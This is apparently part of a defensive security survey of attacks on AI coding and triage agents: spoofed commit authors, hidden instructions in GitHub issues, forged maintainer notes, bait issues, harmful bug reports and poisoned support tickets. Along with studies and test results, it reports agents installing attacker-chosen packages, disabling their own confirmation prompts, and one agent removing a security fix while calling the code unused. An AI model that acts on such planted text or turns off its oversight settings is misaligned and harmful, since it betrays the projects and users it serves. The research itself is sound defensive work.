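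The attackers got in with stolen access tokens, which work without the second login step that GitHub requires of people. They used Dependabot's name only to disguise their commits. Checkmarx thinks they chose it because many developers don't look closely at Dependabot's changes. An agent told to treat Dependabot's updates as routine would have the same weakness if it relied on the name in the commit to identify the author.

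Attackers can put anyone's name on a commit (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), and Checkmarx points out that GitHub doesn't notify the person named. A commit's web address can mislead too. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows a commit under a well-known chief executive's name at an address in GitHub's own `actions/checkout` repository, although the project never merged it. GitHub shares stored commits between a repository and its forks, so a commit made in a fork can also be viewed at the original repository's address. If an issue asks an agent to apply "the fix from this commit" and links to the project's own repository, the agent still has to check that the commit is on one of the project's branches.

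An agent could have compared the commit's author with the account that pushed it. In the July attacks, the pushing account would have been the token's owner, not Dependabot. But the two often differ in honest work too, for instance when a maintainer pushes a contributor's commits. Vanderbilt University's *Who's Pushing the Code* (2025) studied 12.5 million commits and found that impersonation is hard to detect because GitHub treats it like normal collaboration.

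The changes themselves were better evidence. Dependabot proposes new versions of dependencies in pull requests. Updating a dependency does not require adding a workflow that sends out secrets or rewriting every JavaScript file. An agent that looked for Dependabot's pull request, or checked whether the changed files fitted a dependency update, would have had good reason to stop.

A correct record of the sender can also mislead a project. Suppose the project automatically merges a pull request whenever Dependabot triggers the workflow. If the branch contains somebody else's commit and Dependabot then updates the pull request, GitHub correctly names Dependabot as the sender, and the project merges code that Dependabot didn't write. The merge rule should check who wrote each commit as well as who triggered the event.

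Workflows can also check an issue's author when they should check the person who assigned it. Pigweed, a Google project, starts Claude when a trusted person opens an issue, but not when someone assigns one. According to a comment in its workflow file, the association on an assignment event describes the issue's author, not the assigner, so the check would wrongly skip an outsider's issue that a maintainer had assigned. The same check would let a collaborator with only the triage role start the agent by assigning a maintainer's old issue.

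### A maintainer's name shown to an AI reviewer

SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* reports that the security company Manifold Security got a reviewer running Claude to accept malicious code by putting a trusted developer's name and email address on the commit. The workflow had told Claude to approve changes from famous developers automatically, and Claude applied that rule to a name nobody had verified. The demonstration shows that the rule is bad, but not that Claude favours famous names without being told to.

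In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test, giving eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts and changing only a sentence about who had written the code. The five open models flagged an average of 18 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when told the author was a newly hired junior developer rather than a senior security engineer. The gap was 24 points between a first-time contributor and one with thousands of accepted patches. In that second comparison, the prompt also said that another project had rejected the newcomer's inefficient code, so the gap may not reflect experience alone.

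False alarms rose by nearly the same amount, so the models had become more likely to call any code vulnerable, not better at finding flaws. They would therefore raise more unfounded objections to an unknown author's honest work and miss more of a respected author's mistakes.

The author's role affected the three commercial models much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 4 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when the author was the junior developer, while GPT 5.2 flagged about 4 points more when the author was the security engineer. The overall difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was negligible, though individual verdicts changed in both directions. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently.

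These prompts described authors without naming them. In another test, Shahriar and colleagues simulated a review tool and listed a real, well-known Linux maintainer, with name and email address, as the author of vulnerable changes. DeepSeek V3.1 then passed 33% of the vulnerabilities it had previously caught, Claude 23%, Gemini 8% and GPT 6%.

The name alone probably had a smaller effect than these figures suggest. The forged submissions also had a title and branch name that presented the change as a routine security fix, and the original prompts had neither. The test also counted only verdicts that changed from vulnerable to safe, so some ordinary variation between runs would count as success. A cleaner test would keep the title and branch the same and replace the maintainer's name with an unknown one.

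The results are still a good reason to hide the author's name from an AI reviewer that doesn't need it. Telling the reviewer to ignore such details is less reliable. When Shahriar and colleagues combined the forged identity with other reassuring text, a strongly worded warning cut the attack's success rate against Gemini from 45% to 6%, but raised it against Claude from 16% to 25%.

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) submitted changes that brought back 33 known vulnerabilities. Plain claims of authority didn't help and sometimes made the reviewers suspicious. More elaborate arguments for the change succeeded, but the reviewers caught the vulnerabilities again once the description, commit message and code comments were removed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a similar result from a study called ALIBI, in which separating code from unverifiable comments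 protected a model better than telling it to distrust the comments.

A project can therefore check the account with an ordinary script, then give the reviewer the code without the author's name. If the description is hidden too, the reviewer can no longer tell whether the code does what its author intended. To avoid this, the project can run two reviews, one for security without the description and one for purpose with it.

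### When the account is authentic

Requiring an exact account match would have stopped Wiz, and ignoring the name on a commit keeps attackers from passing their commits off as Dependabot's. Neither measure helps against a stolen token or a hostile maintainer, because in those cases the account has the authority it appears to have.

Account theft is the more common problem in recent reports. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) describes two campaigns in which attackers used stolen developer credentials to take secrets and compromise workflows. An attacker may not need a maintainer's account to get a genuine signature. Trend Micro describes how, in April 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in the elementary-data project's workflows to start its release process, which built and signed a malicious package. The signature correctly identified the build system, but no maintainer had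 decided to publish the release.

An agent can sometimes detect a stolen account by asking the owner to confirm an unusual request somewhere the thief can't answer. A reply on GitHub would prove nothing, since the thief could write it. A phone call or a message through the company's chat system might reach the real owner, who would deny having made the request. This check would not have exposed Jia Tan, who owned the account and would have confirmed the request.

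When a maintainer is hostile, someone else needs to review the change. An agent can require this review for releases, new dependencies, workflow changes and anything that weakens a test, no matter who makes the request. Many small projects have only one maintainer, though, and in XZ's case one of the two maintainers was the attacker. The agent can also limit the damage by working with credentials that don't let it publish releases or read secrets, even if a request is fully authorised.

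The remaining option is to judge the change without considering its author. Datadog uses a language model to look for malicious code in pull requests. On a test set of several hundred pull requests, it reports more than 99.3% accuracy and a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on malicious and harmless changes. At 93.5%, the tool would have missed about 13% of the malicious changes if it classified every harmless one correctly.

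Datadog also reports that the tool detected every malicious commit in its collection of known attacks on npm packages. This makes the tool useful against a thief who wants to steal passwords quickly and leaves obvious traces. But Tan spent two years preparing changes that looked like ordinary maintenance, and the most important file in the attack never appeared in the repository, so a tool that scans only pull requests would have missed it.

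## Forged maintainer notes found in public issues

An attacker can write a note in an issue, claim that it comes from the project's maintainers, and hope that an agent believes it. This takes far less effort than earning a place in the project, as Jia Tan spent a year doing with XZ, or waiting for the right account number, as Wiz had to. Aikido's tests on Google's triage agent showed that such a note can work. Nakibly and Babo's census, published in November 2026, measures how often people try this on GitHub.

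A search of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million. A simple check on each post's author would have caught most of them. But nearly all the other hidden text addressed to agents was harmless, and much of it was projects' instructions to their own agents, which can look very much like attacks.

### How the census found hidden text

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. For comments and earlier months, they used GH Archive, the record from which Bargury recovered the deleted Cline issue. In August 2026, the archive held only roughly 2% of the issues that the researchers had collected themselves.

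The researchers first searched a month of text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. This left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording and people discussing or testing injections. They then looked for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives. In issues, pull requests and comments, they searched only for HTML comments, which web pages don't display. After they removed routine markers left by known tools, 4.9 million items (3.4%) still contained hidden text.

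A fast language model flagged 34,448 of these, and a stronger model kept 13,141. The researchers then checked who had written the text. Many projects provide templates for new issues and pull requests, often with hidden guidance for whoever fills them in. GitHub copies the template into each new item, so the project's guidance appears under the contributor's name. The researchers compared the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025. In 7,890 items, or 60%, all the hidden text came from a template. An agent that attributes everything in a pull request to the person who opened it would wrongly attribute this template text to the contributor.

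The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand, checking the whole item, the repository and, where necessary, the project's code. They discarded false alarms, owners' tests of their own agents, 11 declared security tests, 30 attacks on ordinary scripts and 1,028 markers for which they found no AI reader. That left 2,281 findings.

| Category | Findings | Purpose of the hidden text |
|---|---|---|
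| Orchestration | 1,519 | A project instructs or coordinates its own agents |
| Content override | 374 | Someone steers what an agent writes, such as the language of a review |
| Defensive | 345 | A project restricts agents, asks them to identify themselves or sets a trap for them |
| Attack | 43 | Someone tries to turn another party's agent against that party |

The stronger model was poor at recognising attacks. It labelled 1,019 of the items that reached manual review as attacks, and the reviewers agreed on 32. Another 101 were projects' own markers, phrased as orders. The model also classed 11 real attacks as content override. The reviewers often decided by checking the author's history and the project's code, which the model couldn't do.

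The census counts only hidden text, which is its biggest limit. The issue aimed at Cline's triage agent had its instruction in the visible title, so it would not have counted. Trail of Bits hid its instructions to Copilot from the maintainer using markup other than an HTML comment, so the detector would have missed those too. The census also leaves out plainly worded requests to weaken a security check. The researchers found no attacks in comments, but the archive had only a small sample of comments to search. They rightly call their totals lower bounds.

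### What the attackers wanted

Nakibly and Babo list the goal and target of every attack. Combining their lists shows how different the three kinds of attack are.

| Goal | Attacks | Addressed a specific agent the project runs | Named its tools or output fields | Targeted one of six large companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets the agent can reach | 19 | 16 | 2 | 11 |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
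| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 43 | 24 | 9 | 19 |

The six companies are Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic, which adopted AI triage and review early and in public. Of the 24 attacks on a project's own agent, 17 targeted a triage agent, five targeted an agent in the build pipeline and two targeted a code-review agent.

Seven of those eight attacks used the agent's internal names, because someone forging a verdict has to know what a real one looks like. The names appear only in the project's workflow files, but anyone can read those files in a public repository. An agent therefore shouldn't take familiarity with its tools as a sign that an insider wrote the text.

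Google saw less preparation than this when it scanned an archive of the public web for similar instructions. Most were experiments and pranks by individual website owners, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. On GitHub, an attacker can read how a particular agent works before writing to it.

Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that an instruction ran. Nakibly and Babo still count these because such services can receive real secrets. Account age would have been little help in spotting an attacker. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time, and only two were younger than a month.

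### Notes that posed as internal instructions

In July 2026 somebody filed an ordinary-looking issue in `microsoft/agent-framework`, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, with a hidden note to the project's triage classifier. In the note, the author claimed that the issue had already passed review and instructed the classifier to output the values that the project's gate checks. Following the note would have let the author make a judgement that was the classifier's job.

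A month later, an issue in `anthropics/claude-code-action`, the repository for the action that Cline had used, contained a forged maintainer's note meant to control the issue's labels. Three issues in Azure's JavaScript toolkit imitated a triage runbook, a document of standing procedures, and included instructions for the agent to change the labels on a different pull request and conceal the change. An issue in OpenAI's Codex repository contained commands disguised as an update to the labelling agent's instructions. Another, in Google's Gemini CLI repository, described the agent as being in a special maintenance mode and was meant to expose the workflow's access token.

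All of these messages were in the wrong place. To change its triage agent's instructions, a project edits the workflow or the instruction file, and someone with write access merges the change. If a maintainer has already reviewed an issue, there should be a label or a comment from that maintainer's account, which a script can look up. The agent therefore doesn't need to judge whether a note sounds official.

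A pull request to Google's `adk-python` project is a harder case. It contained hidden instructions for the triage agent to comment that the project's bot had verified the pull request. If the agent had complied, the false comment would have come from the agent's own account, and another program that checked only the comment's author would have accepted it.

Microsoft had already built a feature that could help with the forgery in its own repository. In May 2026, it described an experimental addition to Agent Framework that labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, keeps the label through later tool calls, and checks it against a policy before a sensitive tool runs (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's example is a triage agent that reads strangers' issues. Text from an issue would stay untrusted even if it were presented as an internal note.

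Projects rarely remove the forged notes. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one attacked project, Microsoft's Wassette, had deleted the item. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates or background may still read a note written months earlier.

### What an author check would have stopped

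Thirteen of the 43 attacks came from the repository owner's account. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts whose author association was NONE, and one came from an account that no longer exists. A rule that accepts instructions only from owners, members and collaborators would have rejected at least those 29. YunoHost's looser rule, which also accepts anyone with an earlier commit, would have rejected them too, because Nakibly and Babo found no attack by an account labelled CONTRIBUTOR.

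The looser rule probably wouldn't keep that record for long, because an attacker who needed the label could get it with one accepted commit. Under either rule, the project has to check who wrote the text as well as which maintainer starts the agent.

A triage agent still has to read outsiders' issues, but it can use the author check to decide how to use the text. The agent can label a stranger's crash report as a bug, but the stranger has no authority to tell it which label to apply or to declare that the issue has passed review.

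### Bait issues and the visiting agent

On 9 June 2026 one account filed the same issue in eleven repositories it owned. The issue contained instructions for any agent that picked it up to star all of the account's repositories, follow the account and fork the repository before fixing the problem. Stars are public bookmarks that many people read as a sign of popularity. Nakibly and Babo count these issues as attacks, even though the owner wrote them, because the agents at risk belonged to outsiders looking for work.

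An author check would have passed all eleven, because GitHub correctly labelled the account OWNER. The owner's own agent would have been right to follow the issue, because the owner can tell that agent what to do. But a visiting agent works for somebody else, and the owner has no authority over whom that person's account follows or what it stars.

Outsiders normally need a fork to submit a change, so a visiting agent could reasonably fork the repository, fix the problem and ignore the other two demands. To decide which steps to follow, the agent has to compare each one with the job its own user gave it. The author's standing in the repository doesn't help with that.

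Such issues could attract many agents. Anand describes agents that search many repositories for bounties, which are payments for fixing an issue. In one case, a contributor asked a project to purge two pull requests because they contained prompts, a path on the contributor's computer and apparently a wallet address. A bait issue written to obtain such details could do more harm than one written to obtain stars.

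READMEs expose visitors to the same problem. Among the two million most-starred repositories, Nakibly and Babo found four with attacks hidden in the README, using two different texts. In one, a project's lead developer had added an encoded instruction for language models to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other instructed coding agents to run a long download and training procedure without asking their users for confirmation. Its author may only have wanted to make installation convenient, but a visitor's agent should still ask its user. The maintainers controlled both files, so checking who wrote them would have falsely reassured a visitor.

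### Kings_Herald: a request filed by a bot

Kings_Herald is a small game bot on the chat service Discord. Players can ask for new features, and the bot files their requests as GitHub issues, which a coding agent implements for the owner. In September 2026, one player's request for a new command included a hidden addition that would award that player a million points whenever anyone used the command. The player also asked the agent to keep this secret during review and suggested disguising the player's name in the code.

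GitHub's record of the issue would correctly identify the account that filed it, but that account belonged to the bot or to the person whose credentials it used. The player who wrote the request had no GitHub role in the matter. Nakibly and Babo don't say which account the bot uses. If it posts with the owner's token, GitHub would label the player's words OWNER, and they would pass a strict author check. A separate bot account wouldn't solve the problem if the project listed it as a trusted author.

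A post from the bot's account shows only that the bot relayed something. To preserve the task's origin, the bot would have to record the player's Discord identity, mark the request as the player's words and leave approval to the owner. The agent could then treat the command as a suggestion from a player, who can't award himself points. Even without that record, the request for secrecy was a strong sign that the owner hadn't approved this part.

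### Testing the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 attacks to five models to see which would obey. Each model received the item's title and text and played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. It could request a shell command, read a file, add labels or post a comment, but the researchers only recorded these requests and did not carry them out. They repeated every test with HTML comments removed, for 430 runs in all, and counted an action as obedience only if the same model did not take it without the hidden text.

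| Model | Attacks obeyed (of 43) | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer with hidden text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, obeyed any of the attacks. It followed four of the eight that forged a verdict, including the fake runbook in the Azure repository and the fake maintainer's note in Anthropic's. It also followed four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets, but none of the 16 side jobs. It obeyed 19% of the attacks overall, but eleven of the attacks were the same bait issue. Counting that issue once raises the rate to 24%.

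Seven of Luna's eight failures occurred when it was acting as a triage agent. This matters because a project that runs a model on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap one. The forged notes may also have worked better because their requests were so minor. Applying a label, unlike printing credentials, is part of a triage agent's normal work.

The Claude models often resisted the injection by leaving the task undone. Opus gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, so those issues would have gone unsorted. It also gave no answer in six runs with the hidden text removed, apparently because of something in the visible text. Haiku failed to answer only once and often completed the legitimate task while pointing out the injection.

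The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Each model had one attempt at each attack, and a model that obeys 5% of such attacks would obey none of 43 about one time in nine. The researchers also judged only the first response. A coding agent asked to add a command to Kings_Herald would normally begin by reading the code, so its first response would reveal little about whether it would later write the backdoor.

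The tools were also simulated. Isbarov and colleagues avoided this limit by triggering real workflow runs. Microsoft (2026) saw a bot on GitHub follow an attacker's instructions in a public fork of a large documentation project. Any account could start the bot by opening an issue, and the bot could read files and open pull requests. One issue described a harmful addition to a page as diagnostic telemetry, and the bot added it. Microsoft believes somebody was using the fork to test which attacks work.

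Microsoft recommends that a workflow never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. A triage agent must read untrusted input and usually has to set labels, so access to secrets is the one to remove. Nakibly and Babo give similar advice and add that a model's verdict alone should never open a security gate. Following that rule would have made the forged note in Microsoft's repository much less useful.

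### Projects' own markers

Two thirds of the findings were markers, short texts that projects hide in issues and comments for their own agents and scripts to read. In the `aidevops` project, for example, several agents share a queue. To take an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. Another project, Chained, uses a hidden marker to send an issue to a particular Copilot agent.

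Markers are spreading quickly. Nakibly and Babo found 1.9 markers per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 and 10.1 per million in September, and the number of projects using them rose from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no such trend. There are probably many more markers than these figures show, because nearly half of those found were in comments, which the researchers could only sample.

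Markers are plain text, so anyone who can comment in a public thread can type one. If the agents in `aidevops` don't check who posted a claim, an outsider could keep them all away from an issue by claiming it first. The risk is greater for markers that record that a change was approved, that it is ready to merge, or that someone bypassed a check. There are 47 such markers in ten projects, and 28 of them use a single format called fkst.

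Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs that read these markers check the author, so it is unknown how many of the 47 a stranger could forge successfully. They found no attack that copied a marker its target used. The attacker made up the format of the note in `microsoft/agent-framework`. But an attacker who reads workflow files to learn an agent's tool names can also read old threads to learn what an approval looks like.

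thumbrise, in *The First Visible Output*, explains how a small project came to rely on a marker. Its tool, autosolve, analyses issues and posts a comment. Each comment counted as an update to the issue, which prompted the tool to analyse it again. To stop this loop, the tool now searches every comment for a hidden marker and skips the issue if it finds one. As thumbrise describes it, the tool doesn't check who wrote the comment, so a stranger could stop it from analysing an issue by posting the marker.

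thumbrise considered giving the tool a GitHub app and its own account, but decided that the setup was too much trouble for users. The tool posts with a user's access token instead. It could still require the marker to come from the account that owns the token, with no extra setup. The possible harm here is only a missing comment. The same shortcut would be much more serious in a marker that approves a merge.

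Approvals posted as issue comments also need their author checked. GitHub's *IssueOps*, a guide to running processes through issues, includes a sample condition that starts an approval job when a comment begins with `.approve`. The condition checks only the comment's text, though GitHub warns that validation is essential. IssueOps' *Comment workflow setup* notes that anyone who can read a repository can comment there by default, and recommends limiting the command to listed accounts.

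Nakibly and Babo recommend that agents and scripts verify a marker's author before acting on it. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status. autosolve already uses a label this way, analysing only issues that have one.

### Removing hidden text

None of the five models obeyed an attack once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. Copilot has a filter that removes such comments, which Microsoft lists among its protections against prompt injection. A filter like this would have removed all 43 attacks in the census, along with 2,238 pieces of hidden text that were not attacks.

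Removing all HTML comments would disable some useful instructions. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, uses hidden text in its pull request template to keep contributors' agents out of a section where a person must vouch for the testing. Other projects use hidden text to tell an AI reviewer which language to write in. Of the 1,519 markers, 986 address an AI model directly and would stop working. Scripts read the other 533, and a filter between GitHub and the model need not affect a script that fetches the original text. Nakibly and Babo therefore overstate the loss slightly when they say that removing the comments disables every project's own markers.

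The researchers therefore recommend filtering hidden text by author, removing what outsiders wrote and keeping what the project's members and bots wrote. GitHub offers a broader filter for its own agent workflows, described in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. The added breadth is useful when a forged note is in plain view, as Aikido's was.

Filtering by author association alone would remove too many of the projects' own markers. Accounts that GitHub labelled CONTRIBUTOR wrote 299 of them, about a fifth, and Nakibly and Babo had to check the commit history to establish that these people were project leads. Nakibly and Babo still suggest author association as one way to verify a marker, alongside a list of trusted accounts. Looking up an account's permissions would be safer, since the result doesn't depend on whether someone's membership is public.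 Projects would also have to list their bots by name and leave out any bot that, like the one in Kings_Herald, passes on text from strangers.

Template text also needs an exception, because it appears under the contributor's name and a filter that checks only the author would remove the project's own guidance. The filter could compare the text with the template on the main branch, much as the census did, and keep whatever matches.

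The filter would not protect an agent working in someone else's repository from the bait issues, because it would remove hidden notes from strangers but keep the owner's, and the owner was the attacker. Such an agent would do better to remove all hidden text, whoever wrote it. It might then miss a project's request that agents identify themselves, so its user should check the contribution rules before submitting anything.

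## Harmful requests written as ordinary bug reports and tickets

Suppose someone files an issue noting that a project's date-parsing library has had no release for three years and asking to replace it with a newer one. The issue has no hidden text, and its author doesn't claim to be a maintainer. An agent should probably make the change if a maintainer wrote the issue, but if the author is a stranger who controls the newer library, the change lets them run code on the computer of everyone who installs the project.

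Tests of prompt injection don't usually cover cases where the task itself is harmful. UK AISI's *CodeIPI*, for example, pairs a legitimate bug with a planted instruction, then scores separately whether the agent fixed the bug and whether it resisted the instruction. In the request about the date library, the harm is in the task, so the agent has no separate instruction to resist.

### IssueTrojanBench

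In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how often coding agents carry out harmful steps that an issue presents as part of normal development work. They turned six legitimate issues from two Python projects, SymPy (algebra) and requests (web connections), into 696 harmful versions. They ran every version on six combinations of product and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. The agent took the harmful step in 66.5% of runs, or 2,776 according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*.

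The products tested were Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, and the models were GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) breaks the results down by type of request.

| What the issue asked the agent to do | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Install a package whose name fits the project | 96.6% |
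| Change the agent's settings so that it stops asking for confirmation | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script, presented as a validation tool | 59.8% |
| Run a diagnostic script that starts a huge number of threads | 24.9% |

The 66.5% is the plain average of these four rates, so a different mix of requests would have produced a different headline.

Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) attributes the first result to the fact that developers install packages every day. Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious of the three models, but it must still have installed the package about 90% of the time if each type of request had the same number of runs, as the average suggests. It can have complied with at most a quarter of the other requests.

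The second result is harder to excuse because a bug in an algebra library is no reason to turn off an agent's confirmation prompts. Those settings belong to the operator, so even a SymPy maintainer would have no right to change them on someone else's machine.

Codex Desktop complied in 79.2% of runs, Cursor in 66.5% and Claude Code in 41.1%, but these differences seem to come from the models the products ran. Hyrax reports that Cursor's rate was 41.1% with Sonnet 4.6, the same as Claude Code's, and 84.8% with GPT-5.3 Codex, the same as Codex Desktop's with that model. The averages imply that GPT-5.4 also had the same rate, 73.6%, in both products that ran it.

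Singh and colleagues report that the refusals came almost entirely from the models. Of the 1,400 runs in which the attack failed, Vaughan attributes 1,160 to the model explicitly rejecting the request, 240 to a judgement that the source of the text deserved little trust, and none to the software around the model. The software may matter more in other settings, since Vaughan also cites work by Bagmar and Saraf in which the same model caught an attack in one product and installed the package in another.

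The 240 runs are the closest thing to an origin check in the results, but they concern where the text was, not who wrote it. Instructions in an image's alternative text, which describes the picture for people who can't see it, succeeded only 16.7% of the time. The success rate was 72.2% in each of the other five locations: the issue's description, a comment on the issue, a PDF, a website and a comment in the source code. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) also reports that hiding the harmful text, moving it or translating it into Mandarin made almost no difference. An attacker who can make the request sound like normal work therefore has little reason to hide it.

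The rates agree to a tenth of a percentage point, which also suggests that many of the 696 versions behaved like copies of one another. The study probably contains far fewer than 4,176 independent tests, and all of them are based on six issues in two projects.

Singh and colleagues varied the request, its location and its wording, but they don't list the issue author's standing as a variable. Every run used the same task prompt, and the abstract doesn't mention whether that prompt told the agent who had filed the issue. The results therefore show that agents will carry out such requests, but not whether they would do so if they knew a stranger had asked. Researchers could test this by running the same issues twice, once under a maintainer's name and once under an outsider's, and giving the agent the account's real permission level both times.

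Newer models did much better in Nakibly and Babo's replay of real attacks. But those attacks were hidden notes, many of them unrelated to the visible issue, so the improvement may not carry over to a plausible request for a package.

Vaughan and Hyrax each propose a remedy that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Vaughan says that Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, blocks network access by default, so an attempt to install a package would fail. Singh and colleagues tested only the desktop version, and Vaughan knows of no independent test of his claim. Hyrax, which sells automated code review, argues that scanning the finished change could catch all four types. The scan would come too late for the most successful type, because a package can run its code during installation, before there is a pull request to scan.

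### Adversarial bug reports

In an earlier study, which first appeared in September 2025, the whole request was usually the attack. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, wrote 51 bug reports for private copies of five well-known Python projects: Django, Flask, requests, pip and scikit-learn. They gave the reports to SWE-agent, an open-source automatic bug-repair program, which used Claude Sonnet 4. It produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

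In one bug report, a writer posing as an irritated developer complained that a recent security fix in Django was rejecting legitimate web pages and asked for the new check to be removed. SWE-agent removed it, which brought back the vulnerability, and described the removed code as unused. Neither Copilot's review nor CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known kinds of flaw, flagged the change.

Przymus and colleagues tried to catch the attacks before and after the repair. Their best filter for incoming reports was OpenAI's o4-mini with a short prompt asking it to look for anything suspicious. The table shows its results alongside those of Copilot's review of the finished patches.

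| What the report asked for | Reports | Attack succeeded | Flagged beforehand by o4-mini | Security comment from Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test code that leaks secrets or contacts an outside server | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Insecure code in the project | 14 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Removal of an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| A plausible but pointless change | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| An unrelated task, such as a file of the digits of pi in words | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
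| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 30 |

Both tools did best where the requested code was dangerous in any project. They did much worse on requests to remove security fixes, where the danger depends on why the old code was there. Two experts who read the reports had similar trouble. They found the reports plausible at first and could see through most of them on a closer look, but the requests to remove fixes or make pointless changes were less obvious.

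Filters built to detect attacks on language models did even worse. Meta's PromptGuard models, which look for injections and attempts to bypass a model's rules, flagged three of the 51 reports between them, and its LlamaGuard models flagged none. CodeQL found nothing in any of the patches. Copilot's figure of 30 also overstates its performance, because it showed only one of its security warnings with high confidence. Many of the others were in a section that a reviewer has to open, and the reviewer still had to decide that the warning was a reason to reject the patch.

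Together, o4-mini and Copilot's review caught 35 of the 51. Adding all the other filters raised this to 37, but Przymus and colleagues warn that combining filters this way also produces more false alarms.

The costs heavily favour the attacker. Writing a report with a small model cost about $0.0003, checking it with o4-mini about $0.003, and attempting the repair $0.87. An attacker could spend 30 cents on a thousand reports and cost the project about $870, even if a reviewer rejected every patch. Checking who may start a repair would avoid that expense and also stop the pointless requests, which contain almost nothing for a content check to detect.

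Przymus and colleagues point out that requiring people to log in doesn't prevent these attacks, because attackers can create or buy fake identities. Fake identities are much less useful against a permission check, because a new GitHub account has no write access, however convincing its profile. Przymus and colleagues also list restricting repairs to reports from trusted contributors as a possible defence, though they didn't test it.

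### A customer's ticket and an employee's permissions

In a company's support queue, the agent usually acts with the permissions of someone other than the person who made the request. Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated the consequences using Jira Service Management, the version of Jira for support requests, and Atlassian's connector for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the work, published on 19 June 2025, as a proof of concept.

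In the demonstration, an outsider files a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI model. When an employee uses an AI action on the ticket, the agent follows those instructions with the employee's permissions, so the attacker "effectively uses the internal user as a proxy", as Cato Networks writes. The agent either changes something in the company's systems or copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

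The ticket itself never gains any permissions. The customer may be able to read only their own tickets, while the employee can read every customer's. When the employee asks the agent for help, the agent connects to Jira as the employee, and Jira checks the employee's account at each lookup. Those checks correctly pass even when the customer prompted the lookup. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, discusses the attack alongside Atlassian's promise that its connector keeps actions within permitted boundaries. The connector kept that promise in a narrow sense, since the employee was allowed to do everything the agent did.

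Cato Networks used a prompt injection, but an ordinary request could have the same effect. A customer might write, "Please attach the last ten tickets about this error so that we can compare them." An employee would notice that those tickets belong to other companies, but an agent told to resolve the ticket may treat attaching them as a reasonable step. The employee's account gives the agent access to all ten.

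Snyk (2025) recounts how Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs used a malicious Jira support ticket to mislead Cursor, which was reading the queue through a connector. Willison explains in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that the sender may not need a Jira account, since an email to the support desk can become a ticket automatically. Simakov's ticket described an access token as a fault in the code that the agent should find and report to a website. It never called the token a secret, so a filter looking for requests for passwords or credentials could easily have missed it.

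Atlassian warns its customers that letting agents act on people's behalf carries inherent risks. A company can reduce those risks by letting an agent that handles a customer's ticket see only what that customer may see. If the job needs more, an employee can look it up and decide what goes into the reply. Asking the employee to approve the agent's whole plan would protect less well, because she may approve "find related tickets" without thinking about whose tickets those are.

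### The date library again

A content check on the request to replace the date library would test whether the new package exists, whether its name imitates a better-known one, whether it does the same job and whether anyone has reported malware in it. An origin check would test whether the person who wants the change has authority to choose the project's dependencies. A request that should fail one of these checks can still pass the other.

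| | The new library is sound | The new library is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer asks | Both checks pass | Only a content check can catch it |
| A stranger asks | Only an origin check stops the agent from going ahead | Either check can catch it |

A maintainer may recommend a malicious library in good faith. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* makes the broader point that a developer who copies advice from a contaminated source into an issue can give an agent the same harmful text as an attacker would. The agent's patch can then fix the bug and pass every test while adding a vulnerability. The quality of the copied text can't be judged from the developer's permission level.

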